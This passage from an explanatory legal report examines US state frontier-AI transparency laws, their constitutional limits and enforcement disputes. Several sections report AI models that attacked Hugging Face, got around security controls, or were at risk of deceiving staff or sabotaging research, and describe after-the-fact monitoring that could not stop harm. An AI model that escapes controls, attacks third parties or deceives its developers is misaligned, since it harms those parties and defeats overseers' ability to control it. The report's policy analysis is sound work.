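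Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its independent audit requirement a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The table compares the three laws, using the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the source for SB 315.

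| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| What the public gets | Framework; transparency report at each release | Same | Same, plus a summary of the yearly audit and a redacted audit report |
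| What the state gets | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Same, plus a statement of owners and contacts every two years | Same, plus a yearly statement of owners and contacts and the redacted audit report |
| Which office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general also receives incident and audit reports |
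| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule |
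| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement | Same as New York |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers will operate their models in all of them. This seems right for the core duties, since the states define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in nearly the same words. A company could use one framework and one transparency report nearly everywhere.

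Incident reports will be harder to manage. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether an event qualifies might claim that it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which leaves much less room for a long internal debate. New York's office can also share incident reports with other government bodies, including the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

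New York's disclosure requirements could also expand without new legislation. The law allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as requirements covering information from after an incident. Requiring developers to report the number of runs behind each published score would be a natural use of this power, though a developer might argue that such a rule exceeds the office's authority.

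The Illinois audit covers material that none of the other duties cover. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's framework and transparency requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the outcome. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read sensitive files on the developer's premises and take no copies.

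An auditor could therefore ask to see the raw results behind a one-line summary. If Larkfield promised ten runs in its framework and staff stopped after six, a competent auditor should catch it. But the auditor checks compliance and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. A developer with a vague framework would pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

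### California's register of auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors, though it does not yet require frontier developers to be audited. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. At the same time he signed SB 813, which covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law.

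According to CalMatters, the June version of AB 1405 would require the state's Government Operations Agency to open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody could offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, and the public could report misconduct by registered auditors.

The effect of AB 1405 depends heavily on which audits count as "covered". An earlier draft, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises, used the term for audits that another state statute requires. If the final law kept that definition, AB 1405 adds nothing for now to what a frontier developer must disclose, because SB 53 requires no audit. MLex (2026) describes the two bills as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements, and that seems the best way to read AB 1405. The legislature could later add an Illinois-style audit requirement to SB 53 and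 already have registered auditors to carry it out.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around their developer's security.

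(Engadget writes that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. That must refer to an earlier California bill, SB 1047, because legislators did not introduce SB 53 until January 2025.)

The proposal would fill a gap. SB 53 already requires developers to manage the risks of using models internally, but it is unclear whether evaluating a model counts as "internal use". A model in the early stages of training may not yet be a frontier model, because the definition depends on how much computing power has been used to train it.

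The passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring but does not mention reporting. A company could monitor its models closely, record a serious break-in and still decide it was not a critical safety incident. To get that record to the state, the legislature would also have to change the incident definition or write a separate reporting duty. The wording is also narrow, because it covers threats to third parties' confidential information but not, for example, a model that damages a third party's systems without reading anything.

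There was little time to make the change in 2026, because California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in even-numbered years. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* says they cover independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. Those subjects do not include the monitoring of models in training that OpenAI had asked for in August.

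### Federal proposals and the White House accord

When it backed the four bills, OpenAI also called on Congress to set mandatory national rules for advanced AI. No federal statute then imposed disclosure duties like those in SB 53. OpenAI has also said that the industry needs shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", which would go well beyond disclosure by limiting what companies may do.

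All three state laws would let federal standards replace at least some of their requirements. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it would violate SB 53. This option covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to meet California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. New York has a similar rule but requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois would let a federal system replace its whole Act, but only if that system also required independent audits.

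The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker than any of these laws. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it does not require companies to publish or report evaluations, and courts cannot fine them for ignoring it. The FTC might still act against a company that advertised its compliance and then did nothing.

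The accord probably could not replace California's incident reports, because that description includes no standard for reporting incidents. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand for immediate notice of safety incidents is closer to such a standard. If the government put that demand into sufficiently detailed written guidance, California could designate the guidance, and a developer that chose to follow it would then face state penalties for failing to meet it.

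## Constitutional limits on compelled publication

An order to publish information makes a company speak, so the First Amendment applies to the order. The U.S. Supreme Court has long held that the freedom to speak includes a freedom to stay silent. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it ruled for a man whom New Hampshire had prosecuted for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. The Court recognised "the right to refrain from speaking at all". A developer required to post its test results on a website can claim the same right.

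Courts choose among three tests according to the kind of speech being compelled, and the choice often decides the case. They do not treat a food label like the licence-plate motto in *Wooley*. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, nevertheless cites *Wooley* to argue that disclosure laws in general conflict with the First Amendment. It also complains that politicians like these laws too much because they cost the government little, since the state only writes the forms and companies have to fill them in.

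### The three tests

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which usually means showing that a less restrictive measure would not work. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that laws rarely survive this test.

Commercial speech gets less protection than most other speech. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity, but it applied a milder test known as intermediate scrutiny. To restrict truthful speech about a lawful product, the government must show that its interest is substantial and that the rule directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

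The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. A required disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial," reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that a business has little legitimate interest in keeping facts about its services from its customers.

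A state has to show that the speech is commercial before a court will apply either of the milder tests. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, which fits an advertisement much better than a safety report. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also includes required statements that inform people about an actual or potential transaction.

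Judges also disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. Some would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements. The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), when it upheld an ordinance requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

### How the lenient test became narrower

Until 2018, a state that required a business to disclose facts could usually expect *Zauderer* review. That year, the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a case about a California law on pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion. The law required licensed centres to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres to say that they were unlicensed.

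The Court held that both requirements were probably unconstitutional. *Zauderer* did not cover the first notice, because it described the state's services rather than the centre's own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The second notice failed even under *Zauderer*'s lenient standard, since California had offered only a hypothetical reason for it. A safety evaluation avoids the objection about describing someone else's services, because it describes the developer's own product, but it is less clear whether it would count as uncontroversial.

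In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit moved further from the lenient test. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated several categories of content, such as hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals panel treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The panel said a state might be able to require a company to disclose its existing policies, but this law went beyond what transparency required by making companies explain their views in the state's own politically loaded categories.

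*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the frontier AI laws. California's law on children's online safety required companies to report on the risks their services posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because the law made businesses give opinions on which content was harmful and then act on those opinions. It found that the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters and educating parents. SB 53 also makes companies assess risks and describe how they will address them, although its concern is mass casualties and enormous damage rather than children seeing harmful posts.

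Courts have also come to treat some scientific disputes as "controversial." Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how courts ruled against required cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. These rulings could matter for AI, where experts disagree about what many tests show.

More recent Ninth Circuit rulings have been more favourable to disclosure laws. *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report revenue and pricing data for expensive medicines and for those with steep price rises. The panel upheld the law by two votes to one, according to PYMNTS. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, the panel held that the reports are commercial speech and that the requirement to disclose internal pricing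 information survives intermediate scrutiny.

On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, another divided panel issued a split decision on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions, while SB 261 would make those above $500 million publish a report on climate-related financial risk every two years. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the panel let California require figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, which were facts about the company's operations that investors could use.

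The panel held that two other requirements were probably unconstitutional. One made companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which concerned the conduct of independent third parties. The other was the financial risk report, which, in National Law Review's summary, the panel said would compel "subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue". California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead. The ruling is preliminary, but it separates a company's measurements from its predictions about risk, so no earlier decision offers a closer comparison for AI safety evaluations.

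### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first major test of these rules on an AI law concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any system available to Californians, including free ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

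- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, which can be a range
- what types of data points these are
- whether copyright, trademark or patent covers any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the data include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
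- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially

The list is not exhaustive, and the Act does not define how much detail "high-level" requires. It covers systems released as far back as 1 January 2022. It specifies no penalty, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

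Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It sought a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law during the case. In its motion, xAI (2026) argued that the law was too vague to follow and that, as applied to xAI, it violated the First Amendment and took the company's property without payment.

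#### The ruling of March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people decide which AI model to use and how far to trust it. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to eliminate biased training data and so influence the outputs of xAI's models. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that nothing in the Act was meant to regulate outputs.

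The judge was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. xAI suggested that the information might be useless to consumers, but he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use it. He did not have enough evidence to decide whether the Act demanded more than necessary. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but not a likelihood.

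That last step looks open to challenge. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to justify its rule, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the party with the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. If the evidence was too thin to decide whether the rule was necessary, xAI could argue that California should have lost on that point.

Bernal was less persuaded by the vagueness claim. He thought the twelve topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, and he noted that xAI claimed not to know what "dataset" meant but used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. He did not decide whether data used in "development" covers more than data used in "training".

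xAI also failed to show that it would have to reveal a trade secret. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract". Other companies' conduct did not help xAI either. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes a summary from xAI as well. OpenAI's groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and it would not tell a competitor much.

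#### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked it to apply strict scrutiny. It argues that a summary on a website does not propose a transaction, and that the company has no economic reason to publish one. It distinguishes the Oregon drug law because that law makes companies report to an agency, while AB 2013 makes them address the public directly. It also compares AB 2013 to the social media law in *X Corp.* and says that *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertising. In its reply brief, it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

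California answers that the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. It also says that xAI has not named any trade secret it would have to publish.

Several groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs. The fullest available defence of the law comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. They answer the point about economic motive by noting that drug makers have no economic reason to disclose dangerous drug interactions either. They say that Bernal should have used *Zauderer*, since the Ninth Circuit had already held in *CTIA* that it reaches beyond misleading advertisements. They seem to be right about that precedent, though the Supreme Court could still overrule it. They also note that xAI's lawyer compared training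 data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets, which rather undercuts the claim that the summaries are nothing like an ingredient label.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) takes a similar view and asks for relaxed review of laws that help accurate commercial information circulate, although the institute exists to defend free speech. A group of AI researchers told the court that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). AB 2013 does not require test results, but its training data summaries could help outsiders judge whether a published score is meaningful.

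A three-judge panel heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the circuit's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That is a fair question about an open-ended list, and probably the most helpful one for xAI. The panel had not published a decision as of 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and the case before Judge Bernal is on hold.

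Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why even people who care little about training data are following the case. If the panel applied strict scrutiny broadly, companies could use its reasoning against SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give them a better basis to sue than *Zauderer* does. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the non-profit's brief, expects California to win but worries that repeated requests for injunctions could make transparency laws stop and start unpredictably.

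### Scores, thresholds and opinions about risk

Suppose a law required the fictional Larkfield to publish that its model had completed a simulated network attack in three of ten runs. That result is a fact about the company's own product, much like data on its emissions, and a customer might reasonably want to know it. A court could well treat the disclosure as commercial speech and uphold the requirement under *Zauderer*.

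A true score can still mislead, as OpenAI's 80% on the Cyber Range could. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit recognised that a literally true statement can fail the factual requirement if it is misleading. The risk is smaller when the company writes the disclosure itself and can explain how it calculated the score.

"Below our threshold" is also a factual statement, because Larkfield chose the threshold before the test. "This model does not pose a catastrophic risk" is a prediction about what people might do with the model, how well safeguards will hold and how bad the result could be. Under SB 53, a developer making that statement would also be using the state's definition of "catastrophic risk."

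Some parts of SB 53 are safer from constitutional challenge than others. A model's release date, the restrictions on its use and the extent of outside testing are plain facts. A safety framework resembles the existing policies that the *X Corp.* panel thought a state might be able to make companies disclose, though a developer with no framework would have to write one. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most open to challenge. In *Sanchez*, the court rejected compelled predictions about climate risk, and a developer could argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are just as subjective, almost as political, and concern the conduct of third parties, such as hackers.

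California would have good arguments in response. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize assessments made under its own framework, with thresholds it chose, and does not dictate their conclusions. The assessments also concern the developer's own product, whereas *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* involved other people's speech. But a company covered by the climate law would also have written its own risk report, and that law still failed, so California's position looks weaker after *Sanchez*.

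Compelled disclosure is also harder to defend when the information has little to do with a sale. A bank that buys an AI agent may want to know whether the agent breaks out of its test environment, but fewer customers choose a model according to whether it could help someone make a weapon. Information about weapons risk mostly protects people who will never buy the product, so it fits awkwardly into a doctrine about informing buyers. In *Sanchez*, the connection to investors helped California, and a similar connection might help justify requiring disclosure from a developer that sells shares to the public.

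If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could surely show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The dispute would be over whether the state had less restrictive alternatives. Developers already publish system cards voluntarily, and the *Sanchez* panel treated encouraging voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive option. California would have to show that voluntary reports leave out too much. Research on missing details in chemical and biological evaluations would help it do so.

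Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie those facts to a product or its use. A more detailed law on evaluations could therefore be constitutionally safer than a looser one. A requirement to publish the model version, the number of runs, the success rate and the safeguards active during the test would demand more information than SB 53 does but less opinion.

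### Reports that only the state sees

Legislators could try to avoid the problem by requiring developers to send reports to an agency that keeps them confidential, as SB 53 does with summaries of risk from internal use. This would help, but the state could still face a First Amendment challenge.

The main obstacle is *NetChoice*. California's law on children's online safety kept the required risk reports confidential and let the attorney general ask for them, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny. What mattered was that the companies had to form and write down opinions. Confidentiality can also weaken the state's claim to a milder test, since a report that no customer will ever read does nothing to inform customers. (In Oregon, the state can publish what the drug makers report.)

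Governments have, however, required companies to file reports for generations, and *Morton Salt* upheld one such demand against objections other than compelled speech. A demand for existing documents compels even less speech, because nobody has to write anything new. A subpoena for Larkfield's test logs would therefore be much safer constitutionally than an order to write an essay on whether the model might cause a catastrophe, except in unusual cases where the subpoena itself burdens speech or association.

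The Supreme Court may soon settle part of this question. The drug makers' association, PhRMA, has asked it to review the Oregon ruling in *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the petition's first question is whether a government reporting requirement gets only intermediate scrutiny, and survives it, if it corrects "information asymmetries" about a product. On 22 June 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A ruling for PhRMA could endanger confidential reporting requirements as well as public ones.

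### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and publishing it usually destroys its value.

The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), also concerned safety data. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to submit health and safety tests to the Environmental Protection Agency, and Congress later allowed the agency to disclose much of this information. The Supreme Court held that whether disclosure was a taking of property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute had guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so disclosing those submitted in that period could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might publish its data, so it had no takings claim for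 data it submitted from then on. The usual remedy for a taking was payment rather than an order against disclosure.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in favour of companies. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists if publication might reduce health risks. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, blocked the law. The state argued that it could make disclosure a condition of selling tobacco there, but the court did not accept that permission to sell an ordinary lawful product was a fair exchange for a company's recipes.

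In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. Oregon can publish a drug maker's trade secrets only if it decides that this is in the public interest. According to PhRMA, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the ruling means that companies that choose a highly regulated industry cannot expect their secrets to stay confidential. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) calls this an automatic rule that no other federal appeals court has adopted, and the association has asked the Supreme Court to reject it. PhRMA has an incentive to state the holding as starkly as it can, but even on its reading, the rule may not help California much, because AI development is hardly a highly regulated industry yet.

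*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that AB 2013 covers models released years before the law was proposed, which could strengthen a takings claim. SB 53 is much less exposed to this argument because developers testing new models today already know what it requires, and because it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. But redaction means outsiders have to trust a company's claim that a missing passage is really a trade secret.

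A developer would also have to show that an evaluation result has economic value because competitors do not know it. That would be easy to argue for a new testing method or a detailed account of how safeguards work, but harder for a bare score. Larkfield might lose customers if it published its three successes in ten, but a result is not a trade secret on the basis of embarrassment alone.

### The federal order against state AI laws

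President Trump has used the speech argument against state disclosure laws. His executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might make developers disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money.

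The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a judge would still have to decide whether a particular disclosure rule was unconstitutional. xAI brought the case against AB 2013 eighteen days after Trump signed the order. AB 2013 and SB 53 stayed in force, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their own laws.

The speech argument would also apply to federal disclosure rules, because the First Amendment binds Congress and federal agencies as much as the states. Trump's order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. By June 2026, members of both parties in the House had introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the FTC set disclosure rules for training data. A federal law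 could displace California's rules, but a company could challenge that law on the same grounds that xAI is using against AB 2013.

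## What counts as a safety breach

A frontier developer can break the law over its safety evaluations in four main ways. Take the fictional Larkfield, whose model completed a simulated network attack in three of ten runs. If Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, it could:

- fail to disclose, by releasing the model without the required transparency report
- disclose falsely, by reporting that the model never completed the attack
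- depart from its own framework, by stopping after six runs when the framework promised ten
- cause harm, or an unreasonable risk of it, in a way that general law forbids, such as leaving out a safeguard that a careful company would have used

California could penalise Larkfield for a false statement or a broken promise even if the model never hurt anyone.

### False statements under SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to the documents SB 53 requires.

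The Act does not define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person making a decision. If Larkfield misstated the date of its test, that would probably be immaterial. If it said its model had failed every run, a court might well find the statement material, provided the test was relevant to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

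The ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable ...", and the developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose a Larkfield executive reads an old spreadsheet and honestly says the model failed every run. She acted in good faith, but if the final results were in the same folder, her mistake may not have been reasonable. The exception matters because developers often correct evaluation results. A company that checked a score properly and published it honestly should not face a penalty when it later finds a fault in the test.

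Legislators added the exception while amending the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly lists it alongside a cut in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

The penalty depends on severity and is now capped at $1 million per violation. It covers missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failures to follow a framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so customers and victims of an attack cannot, though employees can sue over retaliation. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If Larkfield repeated one misleading sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview, Larkfield and the attorney general could disagree over whether it had committed one violation or three.

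A forum discussion, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, raises the worry that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That may happen in interviews, where they face no penalty for saying nothing. But a large developer must address the risk in its transparency report, and the exception protects honest, reasonable forecasts that turn out wrong.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

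SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the case could become the first test of SB 53.

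The missing safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. A table in OpenAI's framework lists a risk and a set of safeguards for each capability level. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no other condition. The risk column describes how a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls might be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

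The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and concluded that OpenAI had to apply the safeguards because it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's experts agreed.

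The literal reading seems stronger, because the drafters limited the requirement to large-scale internal use and could have added autonomy in the same line. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's commentary on the April 2025 text, also read High cyber capability as triggering the misalignment safeguards, although it added "probably". OpenAI's reading has some support in the table, where the only listed risk involving a misaligned model depends on autonomy.

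OpenAI's defence has a second problem. The company conceded in its system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It applied the High cyber label because it could not rule that level out, yet on autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI should have been equally cautious about both. That would have been more consistent, but the framework sets no High level for autonomy, so it is less clear that OpenAI had promised to do this.

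The system card also describes OpenAI's monitoring of internal use as asynchronous, meaning that the company reviewed the model's actions afterwards and could not step in to prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer that honestly misreads its own framework and fails to follow it. The honest misreading might still make the violation less severe and the penalty smaller. Separately, the card's introduction says that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". This could be misleading if those included the misalignment safeguards, although OpenAI explained its position later in the card.

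No court has decided whose interpretation of a framework should apply. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to read penalty laws narrowly, which would help it. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Enforcing promises that companies write themselves

Mowshowitz points out that enforcement of this kind falls hardest on companies that make specific promises and admit to missing them. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be very hard to catch in a breach. It can also weaken its framework before a launch, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

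Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's perspective in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that companies are already doing something similar. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. She wants outsiders to set minimum standards, and also cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 is right to leave the details open because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify them. Both points have merit, but even under a flexible law, someone other than the developer must decide whether the developer kept its commitments.

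OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework create a similar difficulty. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, whereas her February report treated it as binding under SB 53. A company chooses what to promise, but SB 53 binds it to whatever it adopts as its framework under the Act. Because OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework separately in May, California might first have to prove that a promise in the Preparedness Framework is also part of the framework that SB 53 enforces.

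The dispute resumed after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that those models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February defence. Some experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But one definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the exploits used in the attack might not meet that definition.

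### Negligence and the price of a safeguard

General law applies regardless of what a company has promised. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful person would have, and thereby caused the injury.

The best-known way to decide whether a precaution was necessary comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner has a duty to take the precaution when B is less than P × L.

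Suppose checking users' identities would cost Larkfield $2 million, and the attack it is meant to prevent would cause a $500 million loss. The table shows how the result changes with Larkfield's estimate of the attack's probability.

| | Estimated probability of the attack | Expected loss (P × L) | Cost of safeguard (B) | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | 0.1% | $500,000 | $2 million | No |
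| After the evaluation | 1% | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |

The safeguard becomes worth its cost at a probability of 0.4%. Larkfield did nothing unlawful by running the evaluation or building a model that did well on it. But once Larkfield raises its estimate to 1% because of the result, releasing the model without identity checks could be negligent, even though the same release would have been acceptable a month earlier.

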